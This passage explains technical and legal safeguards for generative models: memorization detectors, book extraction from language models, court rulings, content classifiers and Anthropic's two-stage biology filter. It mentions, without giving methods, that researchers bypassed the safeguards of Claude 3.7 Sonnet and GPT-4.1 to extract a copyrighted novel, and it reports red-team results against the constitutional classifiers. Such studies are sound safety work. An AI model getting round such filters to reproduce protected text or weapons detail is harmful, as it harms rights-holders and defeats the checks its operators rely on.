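Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, argue that the length of the difference is informative mainly at high noise levels. There, the probabilities curve about equally in every direction. At low noise they curve much more in some directions than in others (this is the anisotropy of the title), and a single length says less. But another sign of memorization appears: the difference ε_c − ε_∅ points in nearly the same direction as ε_∅, because both lead to the memorized image. If the difference departs from perfect alignment by at most a fraction r, the cosine of the angle between the two is at least (1 − r)/(1 + r). For r = 0.1, that is 0.82. The detector adds the two signs together:

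M = γ₁ · cos(ε_c − ε_∅, ε_∅) at low noise + γ₂ · ‖ε_c − ε_∅‖ at high noise,

where γ₁ and γ₂ are weights. It never generates the picture. It gives the network pure noise, tells it once that generation is starting and once that it is nearly finished, and compares the predictions.

*Broken Memories* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that memorized images often came out with broken details under the default settings of early versions of Stable Diffusion. The researchers attribute this to the strong pull of the prompt, which makes the program overshoot at each step. With another common sampling method, the final picture looks normal, but the steps are still abnormal. Their detector compares the size of each step, ‖δ_t‖, with the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t for 50 ordinary prompts. The score is the largest value of |‖δ_t‖ − μ_t| / σ_t during generation.

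Both studies used 500 memorized and 500 ordinary prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the percentage of memorized prompts that each detector caught at a 1% false-positive rate, with one or four random starting points per prompt.

| Detector | Anisotropy study, 1 start | Anisotropy study, 4 starts | Degraded-generation study, 1 start | Degraded-generation study, 4 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
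| Text-conditional signal (2024) | 89.6 | 94.4 | 91.6 | 97.0 |
| With curvature (2025) | 90.8 | 98.2 | 84.8 | 98.2 |
| Anisotropy (2026) | 93.5 | 98.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Degraded generation (2026) | not tested | not tested | 92.2 | 97.2 |

The figures for the degraded-generation study use the first three steps of generation, except those for the curvature method, which needs only the start. When the detectors could use every step of a single generation, the 2024 signal did slightly better than the new one, at 91.4% against 90.4%. The two studies' figures for the older detectors also differ by two to six points on a single start, about as much as the improvements they report. The anisotropy method has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 1.1 seconds for ten prompts compared with 5.4 for the curvature method. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the anisotropy method detected 79.1% of 219 memorized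 prompts from one start, compared with 73.9% for the 2024 signal.

A false-positive rate of 1% means five mistakes among the 500 ordinary prompts in these tests, but it could be a bigger problem on a real service. If one prompt in 10,000 were memorized, the same rate would produce about 100 false alarms for every memorized prompt. An operator could accept that if each false alarm only changed the picture slightly, but hardly if it led to a refusal.

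The results also depend heavily on one collection of 500 prompts, which Webster published in 2023 and most later work on the subject uses. According to Di and colleagues, no such collection exists for newer models. The prompts are not very varied. Di and colleagues sorted them into 12 groups, one of which consists of captions for products of the flooring brand Shaw Floors. When they gave all 500 to Stable Diffusion 3, they found little memorization, but they point out that the newer model may have memorized different images. These tests don't show how many of any such images the detectors would find.

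Reference-free detectors also need the network's internal predictions, so a photographer cannot use them to check a commercial service from outside. They do not identify the work either, so they would flag a licensed photograph or a painting out of copyright as readily as a protected picture.

### Copied foregrounds

A similarity score for the whole image can miss a copied part. If a generator reproduces a photographed backpack exactly but places it in front of a new landscape, the overall similarity may be low, even though the photographer would object to the copied backpack. Di and colleagues developed a measure called FB-Mem for such cases. It segments the generated image and the training image into foreground and background, then uses MS-SSIM to compare the whole images, the foregrounds and the backgrounds. If the whole images are similar enough, FB-Mem reports a verbatim copy. Otherwise,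 it checks for a copied foreground and then for a copied background.

The researchers used FB-Mem to test three existing methods that change a model's weights to stop memorization, by switching off neurons, pruning connections or training the model further. Most of the versions they tested removed more than 90% of the verbatim copies, and copied backgrounds largely disappeared. But copied foregrounds persisted, so a developer who counted only verbatim copies would have overestimated how well the methods worked.

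Di and colleagues also found that one prompt can produce copies of many training images. In 20 attempts with the same prompt, the model sometimes reproduced as many as 17 different ones. Comparing an output only with the training image paired with the prompt can therefore miss a copy of another one.

FB-Mem has its own weakness because it treats the foreground as the part that matters. This is reasonable for a product or a portrait, but the most original part of a still from a film may be the painted set behind the actors. The foreground may also be an everyday object that anyone can photograph.

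### Steering away from a memorized image

Once a program has detected memorization, it can refuse the request, start again with a different prompt or correct the picture as it forms. Huang and colleagues' program corrects the picture when the size of a step and the size of the estimated final image are both outside their normal ranges, by moving both back towards those ranges. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this reduced the share of memorized images to 0.0% and added about 0.01 seconds per picture. An image counted as memorized if its SSCD similarity was above 0.5, so the test has the same weaknesses as SSCD and might miss a copied foreground on a new background.

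A method called GUARD, from Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), *You Don't Need All That Attention*, pushes generation away from the memorized image and pulls it towards a substitute. It replaces the usual formula for guidance with

ε_∅ + s(ε⁺ − ε_∅) − r(ε⁻ − ε_∅).

Here ε⁻ is the ordinary prediction for the prompt, which would lead to the memorized image. The last term pushes away from it with strength r. The middle term pulls with strength s towards the substitute ε⁺, a second prediction for the same prompt. Without this pull, the repulsion could make the picture incoherent or unrelated to the prompt.

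GUARD computes ε⁺ by changing the network's cross-attention, which determines how much each token of the prompt influences each part of the picture. Memorized prompts tend to have a few tokens with very high attention. GUARD takes each token's highest attention anywhere in the picture and selects the tokens for which this value is more than about three standard deviations above the average. It then reduces their attention scores and runs the prediction again. Because the tokens differ from prompt to prompt, it repeats this search at every step. If it finds none, ε⁺ equals ε⁻ and the formula becomes ordinary guidance with strength s − r.

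Zhao and colleagues limited their main test to prompts with an initial SSCD similarity above 0.7, because easier cases would have made every method look more effective. GUARD also had the best overall similarity scores when they used all 500 prompts. The table shows the average similarity to the training image in the main test, so lower values are better.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4, verbatim | Stable Diffusion 1.4, template | Stable Diffusion 2.0, template |
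|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.735 |
| Best earlier method in each column | 0.113 | 0.479 | 0.260 |
| GUARD | 0.079 | 0.517 | 0.193 |

GUARD nearly eliminated the similarity in verbatim cases. For template copies on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an earlier method did better, and GUARD's average similarity remained above 0.5, which researchers commonly take as a sign of a template copy. The pictures also matched their prompts less well. In verbatim cases, the average score on the usual measure of this match fell from 0.346 to 0.266, although the original score was high partly because the model was returning the picture the caption described. The pictures improved on another measure, which compares their realism and variety with those of real pictures.

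The test compared each output only with the training image paired with its prompt. One prompt has been found to produce copies of 17 images, so some outputs counted as successes could have resembled other training images.

GUARD needs no examples of forbidden works because it steers away from the model's own memorized prediction. This makes it convenient for preventing copies but unsuitable for most other harms. For example, a prompt for a nude image of no specific person may not cause unusual attention in the model, and a substitute prediction for the same prompt would still lead to a nude image.

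### Books in language models

Language models memorize too, and researchers can measure how much of each book they have memorized. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. All the books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several companies have used for training. The researchers moved through each book in small steps, each time giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50.

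That probability is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens. Even if a model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, the product is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorized if the product was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. To check that this threshold was strict enough, they tested it on books published after the models' training ended. Only copyright notices and popular quotations reached 0.1%.

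Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model had memorized about 0.6% of the passages in Books3 on average, but the share varied widely between books. The next table shows how much of two novels lies within passages that a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
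| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had also memorized George Orwell's *1984* almost completely. Passages it would reproduce at least one time in four cover 54% of the book. For most of the 200 books, however, the memorized passages covered less than 2% of the text. The models hardly memorized *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Cooper and colleagues conclude that such differences complicate class actions on behalf of all authors, because one author may have a strong claim about copying and another almost none.

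Companies that sell access to their models add safeguards, including training the models to refuse requests and filtering their outputs. Ahmed and colleagues tested four such models in August and September 2025 and scored the results with the longest-match method described above. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 first, but not those of the other two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of three other books, two of them out of copyright.

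These are the best results for each model, with different settings, so they cannot be used to rank the companies. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. All four models are now old, and the experiment does not show how their successors would behave. Still, safeguards in widely used products failed to stop a model from reproducing a very famous book. An exact-match filter should have been able to block the copying, since the book's text is easy to obtain. The researchers told the companies about the problem in September 2025, and 90 days later their method still worked on some of the systems.

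### What courts count as a copy

A copy of a memorized work can exist in a model's output and in the model itself. Courts generally have little difficulty finding that an output that reproduces a song or an article is a copy in the ordinary sense, but they disagree about whether the model also contains one.

In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case over song lyrics brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that both a model's outputs and the text memorized inside it can be infringing copies. The decision was under appeal when they wrote in January 2026.

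Also in November 2025, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about a model's weights. The photograph agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, and the judge held that the company's model, Stable Diffusion, was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs. Getty then asked the Court of Appeal to find Stability AI liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

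The Munich court went further in July 2026, in a case that GEMA brought against the American music generator Suno over six songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court found four infringements: copying the songs for training in the United States, memorizing them in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and producing outputs that reproduced the songs. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses some detail but still contains the picture or the music. It applied American law to the training and rejected Suno's fair use defence, partly because Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to get the songs. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that the ruling forbids outputs that closely imitate the six songs, and Rath's *Klage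 der Gema* (2026) adds that Suno must pay damages.

The Munich and London decisions partly reflect different evidence. In Munich, the claimants could show that the model reproduced their songs, and the court reasoned that the model must contain them. The experiments on books support this reasoning for heavily memorized works, but they also show that it does not apply to every work in the training data, because the same model can contain nearly all of *Harry Potter* and almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*.

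American courts have said less about memorization. In the two decisions that Ahmed and colleagues discuss, the judges found that training a language model can be fair use, within limits. They noted that the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal research service on material owned by Thomson Reuters. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

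The European Union's highest court may soon address AI outputs directly. In a non-binding opinion, one of its advisers has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright in news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

### Whether a threshold can replace the legal test

Suppose an operator blocks every output containing a passage of at least 100 words that matches a book or song on file. Ahmed and colleagues use the same minimum as evidence of memorization. The rule would stop long extracts from *Harry Potter*, but also from *Frankenstein*, which anyone may copy. It would let through a 40-word chorus, which may be the most valuable part of a song. Lowering the limit to 30 words would catch the chorus but also block more short quotations in reviews and news reports, many of which are lawful.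 No single limit can correct both errors, because an operator cannot tell from the length of a match whether the work is still protected or why the user is quoting it.

The operator can improve the rule by removing out-of-copyright works from the reference set, recording which owners have granted licences, and setting a lower threshold for lyrics and poems than for novels. Each change makes the filter more useful, but also makes its decisions depend less on the threshold and more on human judgements about the law.

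Detecting copies of music and images requires choosing a similarity measure as well as a threshold. A new performance of a GEMA member's song may have the same melody and words as the original recording but none of its sound, so a detector that compares recordings could give it a low score. The Munich court would still have to consider whether the performance closely imitates the song. Two photographs of a product may get a high SSCD score because they share an arrangement that any photographer would use for that product, which copyright may not protect.

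Cooper and colleagues treat a 0.1% chance of producing a passage as strong scientific evidence that a model has memorized it, and they caution that the law may need a different threshold. If a user would need about a thousand tries to get one copy, the practical risk may be small, but a popular service that received the same request a million times could produce about a thousand copies. The researchers also cite their own later work, which shows that choosing tokens more systematically can often recover such a passage nearly word for word on the first attempt.

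A threshold on outputs has no effect on a copy inside the model. Even a perfect output filter would have prevented only one of the four infringements that the Munich court found against Suno. Under the London ruling, by contrast, the weights are not a copy, so an operator there can concentrate on outputs. A company that offers the same model in both countries would have to comply with the stricter ruling by licensing the works, keeping them out of the training data or removing them from the weights.

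## Detecting whole categories of content

A copy detector can compare an output with a stored work, but a nudity detector has to generalise from examples because most of the pictures it should stop do not exist yet. Operators need such detectors even after cleaning the training data. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on 7.85 million pictures, after removing every picture that an automatic classifier had flagged as unsafe. They then gave it 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of them meant to produce unsafe pictures, and the same classifier flagged 16.6% of the results. When they instead removed every training picture that any of four classifiers had flagged, the figure fell only to 13.6%.

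### From a written policy to a working filter

An image service that wants to ban sexual content first needs a definition of it. Many researchers borrow their definitions from the content policy of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used a version with 11 categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. Some of these are hard for a detector to identify, because whether a picture is deceptive or spam depends largely on how somebody uses it, which the picture itself may not show.

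The staff then have to divide the category. LlavaGuard, the classifier that Friedrich and colleagues used to clean their data, has one category for sexual content and another for nudity, so an operator could ban pornography and still allow life drawing. The test set in *SafeVision* (2025) divides the content further, with separate labels for sex organs, women's breasts, adult cartoons and pictures that are merely "sexy". The operator still has to decide what each label covers, such as whether the one for women's breasts includes breastfeeding or a photograph of a mastectomy scar.

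Next, people apply the definitions to examples. Qu and colleagues collected 12,932 pictures by searching for 158 keywords. Two of the researchers independently marked each picture as safe, unsafe or impossible to judge, a third joined in when they disagreed, and the majority decided. To measure agreement, they used a version of kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

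where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected from chance. Their score was 0.47. If two people each call half of the pictures unsafe, they will agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.47 then means that they actually agree on 73.5%. These annotators were colleagues who had read the same definitions, so a service's users would probably disagree more. Majority voting also hides the disagreement from the classifier, which learns from a two-to-one decision as if it had been unanimous.

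Agreement between annotators can be higher. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two annotators labelled 400 generated pictures as safe or unsafe and reached a kappa of 0.786, perhaps because they had only two labels.

The developers then train a classifier on the labelled pictures, and their choice of examples affects what it learns. If most of the pornography in the training set shows bedrooms, the classifier may learn to flag bedrooms. *SafetyPairs* (2025) provides over 3,000 pairs of pictures that developers can use to check for such mistakes. Each pair has a safe picture and an unsafe one that differ only in the details that matter for safety.

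The classifier produces a score, and the operator has to choose a threshold. Hao and colleagues suggest setting a target for the share of generated pictures that are not harmful (the safe rate), both overall and for each kind of harm. They also warn that moderation can fall more heavily on content about marginalised groups. An operator can test for this by comparing prompts such as "people at church" and "Asian people at church", which should produce safe pictures equally often.

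Finally, the service can block a flagged picture automatically, send it to a human reviewer or let the user appeal. A reviewer can consider context that the classifier lacks, such as the user's explanation that the picture is for a medical leaflet. If the developers later train on the reviewers' decisions, those decisions become part of the policy too.

### What the detectors measure

Qu and colleagues describe three older image classifiers. NudeNet, a neural network trained from scratch on labelled photographs, detects only nudity. Q16 covers a broader range of morally objectionable content, but not sexual content. It compares a picture's CLIP embedding with two others, one for morally positive pictures and one for morally negative ones, which its developers tuned on labelled photographs. The safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP, and covers 20 sensitive concepts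 such as "nude" and "porn".

Researchers often use Q16 and NudeNet together and count a picture as unsafe if either flags it. In Qu and colleagues' tests, this combination had an F1 score of 0.665. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe pictures that are flagged), so a perfect classifier scores 1.

These classifiers have fixed categories, so an operator who wants to add one, such as propaganda, needs new training data. Newer detectors use language models that can take the policy as part of their input. Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, classifies the text of prompts and answers. Llama Guard 3 Vision also accepts pictures, as do LlavaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma 2, both from 2025. A general-purpose model can do the same job. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives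 the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B a list of ten categories and asks whether a picture contains any of them.

One of the ten is intellectual property infringement, but detecting it seems too much to expect from a category detector. The model might recognise a famous cartoon character, but it would probably miss a copy of an obscure photograph because it has no reference set.

The wording of the policy affects how well these models classify content. Qu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4V with three prompts. It had an F1 score of 0.61 when they asked it only to classify a picture as safe or unsafe, 0.68 when they included definitions of the categories, and 0.71 when they also told it to disregard its own definition. It was the most accurate of the eight classifiers they tested, but it took about 50 minutes and $20 to classify 1,000 pictures.

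All of these image detectors need a finished picture. A prompt filter can act before the picture is made, but the same prompt can produce safe or unsafe pictures depending on the random noise from which generation starts. Liu, Zhang and Long (2026), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, wrote 7,640 prompts on unsafe subjects and generated ten pictures from each. About 90% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture, but only 54% of all the pictures were unsafe.

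The detector Wukong examines a picture while it is still forming. At the tenth step, out of typically 50, it takes the generator's internal representation of the picture. It also has embeddings for seven category words, such as "violence", and uses the generator's own cross-attention weights to find where the picture matches each word. A small trained network turns these matches into seven probabilities, and Wukong stops generation if the highest is above 0.5.

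On three test sets, Wukong classified 94.5%, 85.8% and 92.3% of pictures correctly, while the best prompt filter was right about 75% of the time on each. Wukong can reject a request in 1.9 seconds, whereas a system that generates the whole picture first takes more than ten. Harmless requests still go through every step, so most users would notice no difference in speed.

The accuracy figures are less impressive because the labels came mainly from another model, GPT-4o-mini, and people checked only about 10% of the pictures. The figures therefore largely measure agreement between two programs. Liu and colleagues also describe Wukong as about as accurate as filters that check finished pictures, but they did not compare it with any.

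### Real photographs and generated pictures

Developers trained many older classifiers on real photographs, and operators then applied them to generated pictures. Qu and colleagues tested how well this works, using real pictures from LAION-5B, a huge collection from the web, and generated ones from Lexica, a gallery where users share them. After they discarded pictures that nobody could judge, 10,146 remained, of which 40% were unsafe. The table shows the classifiers' F1 scores for sexual content.

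| Classifier | Trained on | Real pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Real photographs | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| NSFW_Detector | Real photographs | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated pictures | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V | General material | 0.866 | 0.827 |

The two classifiers trained on photographs did worse on generated pictures, while the one trained on generated pictures did better. The pattern does not hold for every category. Q16, also trained on photographs, fell from 0.693 to 0.612 on violence but rose from 0.630 to 0.836 on shocking content.

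Many of the mistakes involved pictures in an artistic style or grids of small pictures, both common on Lexica. To test whether these features caused the mistakes, the researchers took photographs that the classifiers had flagged correctly and made versions that looked like oil paintings or were arranged in grids. They discarded versions whose content had changed, which left 17 photographs and 153 versions. The classifiers generally made more mistakes as the style became stronger or the grid larger.

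Whether the paintings should count as mistakes depends on the policy. Qu and colleagues judged pictures by their content, regardless of style, but they call it an open question whether unsafe content is still unsafe in a work of art. For a museum's image service, a classifier that allows painted nudes might be working properly.

The classifiers also did much better on some categories than on others, with average F1 scores close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking content but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. Q16 missed 31% of hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 17% of safe ones, while GPT-4V missed 14% and wrongly flagged 43%. Recognising hate often requires knowing what a symbol means and why somebody is showing it, because a history teacher, for example, may have a good reason to show a swastika.

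Newer classifiers still give conflicting results on generated pictures. Friedrich and colleagues ran four classifiers on 7.94 million generated pictures and 1.5 million real ones. The next table gives the percentage that each classifier flagged.

| Classifier | Generated pictures | Real pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.21 | 0.94 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.72 | 1.07 |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 2.43 | 1.18 |
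| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 12.76 | 3.38 |

Nobody labelled these pictures by hand, so the figures do not show which classifier is right. Llama Guard 3 Vision may have a broader policy, make more mistakes, or find unsafe pictures that the others miss. The other three classifiers also passed 85% of the generated pictures that LlavaGuard passed, and about 95% of the real pictures that it passed. The two collections also differ in subject matter, which may explain part of this gap.

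The classifiers were more consistent in how they ranked the generators. All four detected more unsafe outputs as the share of unsafe pictures in the training data rose from 0% (the cleaned data) to 1.2% and then 5%. They may therefore be adequate for comparing safeguards in experiments, even though their absolute figures are unreliable.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* provides the human labels that this comparison lacks, though for only 400 generated pictures. The Stable Diffusion checker agreed with the annotators on 59.0% of them, little better than chance. Unsafe Diffusion, an older research classifier, agreed on 73.5%, and the Moderation API tool agreed on 89.2%. Detectors for generated pictures have improved, but an operator who chooses one because it is popular or free may get a poor one.

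### Most flagged requests can be harmless

When harmful requests are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones, just as they can with rare memorized prompts. Suppose 0.1% of requests are harmful, and a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. For a million requests, the results would be as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
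| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged requests, or about 9%, are harmful. In general, if a share π of requests is harmful, the detection rate is d and the false-positive rate is f, the harmful share of flagged requests is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Test sets usually hide this problem because they contain so many harmful examples. If 40% of the requests were harmful, as with the pictures in *UnsafeBench*, 98% of what the same detector flagged would be harmful.

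An operator can reduce false positives by raising the detector's threshold. But for half of the flagged requests to be harmful, the false-positive rate would need to fall from 1% to about 0.095%, even if the detector still caught 95% of harmful requests. In practice, a higher threshold would also cause the detector to miss more harmful requests.

A second detector can help. If it has the same error rates and checks only the 10,940 flagged requests, it would flag about 902 of the harmful ones and 100 of the harmless ones, so 90% of the requests flagged twice would be harmful. The two detectors together would catch 90% of all harmful requests, whereas one detector alone would catch 95%. This calculation assumes that the detectors make independent mistakes, which is optimistic if both were trained on similar examples, because if one wrongly flags a medical question, the other may well do the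 same.

The right threshold also depends on how bad each kind of error is. The first detector flags about 10.5 harmless requests for every harmful one. Blocking every flagged request is worthwhile only if letting a harmful request through is more than about 10.5 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That may be false for mild nudity on an art website, but it is almost certainly true for instructions that could help someone make a biological weapon. The operator can also make false positives less harmful, for instance by having a person review the request or answering with a less capable model.

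### A filter for biological weapons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has published unusually detailed figures on such a filter. It calls its detectors constitutional classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and block. Other models use these rules to write training examples. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), caused about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

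In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed by checking in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that uses numbers the language model already computes while writing its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model evaluates the question and answer together, and the system combines the two scores. The first threshold can be low because passing it only triggers a closer check. In an earlier two-stage version, the researchers set the first threshold to catch the vast majority of known attacks, and the second so that the second classifier on its own would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

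The final system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic in December 2025, without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05%. In a million exchanges, that is 55,000 second-stage checks and 500 refusals. The false-positive rate can hardly be higher than 0.05%, since that figure includes any correct refusals. Most refusals could still be mistakes. If ten of the million exchanges were really about weapons and the system caught all ten, only 2% of its refusals would be correct.

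To measure detection, Anthropic paid people to try to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it produced answers with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost compared with previous system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
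|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for question and answer | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and language model | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses much less computation, but the improvement in detection is less certain. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the version with two language-model stages, they would have found fewer than two, so the difference could easily be chance. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate with the first version's 0.38%, but they measured the previous system's rate at 0.073%, which is probably a fairer comparison.

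Anthropic accepted many more false positives when it released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at first and passed them to a weaker model. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards across all subjects triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A biology teacher would have triggered them far more often, since almost all of the teacher's questions would have gone to the weaker model.

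In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the new classifier passed about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. Users should now have much less trouble asking about laboratory results, symptoms or school biology. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally blocked harmful requests, but it did not publish a detection rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change made the filter easier to evade.

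The filter still blocks professional questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, where harmless and dangerous work can look the same. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Better labels would not fully solve this problem, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker could send the same question.

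Anthropic also considers who is asking. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It kept the same biology safeguards for Fable 5.1, which is open to everyone. Life scientists who pass a verification programme can use Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards.

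## Recognising a person and checking consent

Anthropic can check a biologist's credentials once and then give them access to a less restricted model. Permission to show somebody's face is harder to check, because it comes from the person in the picture rather than the user, and may cover some pictures but not others. Face and voice recognition can help an operator determine whether an output identifies a real person, but the operator needs another way to find out whether that person has allowed this use.

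Suppose two customers ask an image service for an advert showing the same actor, and the service returns identical files. One customer is a coffee company that has a contract with the actor, and the other is a scammer. A program that examines only the file must treat both customers alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.

### Harms from a likeness

Bariach and colleagues reviewed research on online harms, most of it about earlier deepfakes, and sorted the harms from generated likenesses into seven groups. The table gives an example of each and the point at which the harm usually begins.

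| Harm | Example | When it usually begins |
|---|---|---|
| Reputational | Will Smith as Adolf Hitler in an invented television series | Distribution |
| Sexual | A fake nude of a real person | Generation or distribution |
| Child sexual abuse imagery | An abuser alters a photograph of a real child | Generation |
| Security | A fraudster advertises a dubious product with a celebrity's face | Distribution |
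| Representational | A model gives a Japanese emperor a Western-style lunch | Generation |
| Misinformation | Police officers appear to arrest a politician | Distribution |
| Illocutionary | A public figure has to deny something that never happened | Distribution |

"Illocutionary", a term from the philosophy of language, here means that the fake forces somebody to make a statement they would rather not make. Private individuals suffer a version of this harm when they have to plead with one website after another to remove a picture. The groups overlap, since a fake nude can also ruin a reputation. Bariach and colleagues accept that their list may be incomplete.

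They also distinguish harms visible in the picture from harms that depend on context. A nude of an identifiable person can hurt that person no matter who sees it. A fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest does political damage only if viewers know who he is and believe the picture. Labelling the picture as artificial would therefore help much more with the fake arrest than with the nude.

Where an operator should check for a likeness depends on how the person's identity reached the model. If the model can already generate a celebrity's face, a user only has to type the name, so the operator can check the prompt. If it can't, somebody can train a small add-on file, known as a LoRA, on photographs of the person, and the prompt may then contain only a made-up label instead of the name. In an app that undresses people in photographs, the face comes from the uploaded picture, which the operator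 can check before generating anything. None of these checks protects people from a user who downloads the model and runs it on their own computer.

### Matching faces and voices

Face matching begins with enrolment. A person supplies photographs or a short video, and a neural network turns the face into an embedding, which the operator stores as a template. When a new picture arrives, the program finds each face, computes its embedding g and compares it with the stored template e. It reports a match if

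cos(g, e) ≥ t,

where t is a similarity threshold that the operator chooses. Voice matching follows the same steps with a few seconds of speech.

A higher threshold lowers the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the program accepts. It also raises the false non-match rate, the share of comparisons between two samples of the same person that the program rejects.

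In a one-to-one comparison, the program checks a single claimed identity, as when a phone checks its owner's face. In a one-to-many search, it compares the face with everybody enrolled, so there are many more chances of a mistake. If the false match rate is f and the register contains N other people, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ,

provided that the comparisons are independent. For a false match rate of one in a million and a million enrolled people, this gives

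1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

If an operator generated a million pictures of invented people and searched this register for each face, the program would wrongly link about 630,000 of the pictures to someone. Reducing the chance of a wrong link to 1% per picture would require a false match rate of about one in 100 million, and at that stricter threshold the program would miss more real likenesses.

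Real comparisons are not independent, because some faces resemble many others. The average would still be one false match per picture, but the matches would be concentrated on fewer pictures, so the chance that a given picture has at least one would be lower than 63%.

Operators can often avoid such a large search. If the prompt names an actor, the program can compare the output with that actor's template alone. Searching a register of only 1,000 celebrities also keeps the chance of a false match to about 0.1%. But neither method works when a user uploads a photograph of an unnamed private individual.

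The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) continually tests commercial face-recognition algorithms. With good border and visa photographs and a false match rate of one in a million, the best algorithms have recently missed well under 1% of pairs that show the same person. Matching is harder when the lighting is poor, the face is turned away or the photographs were taken many years apart.

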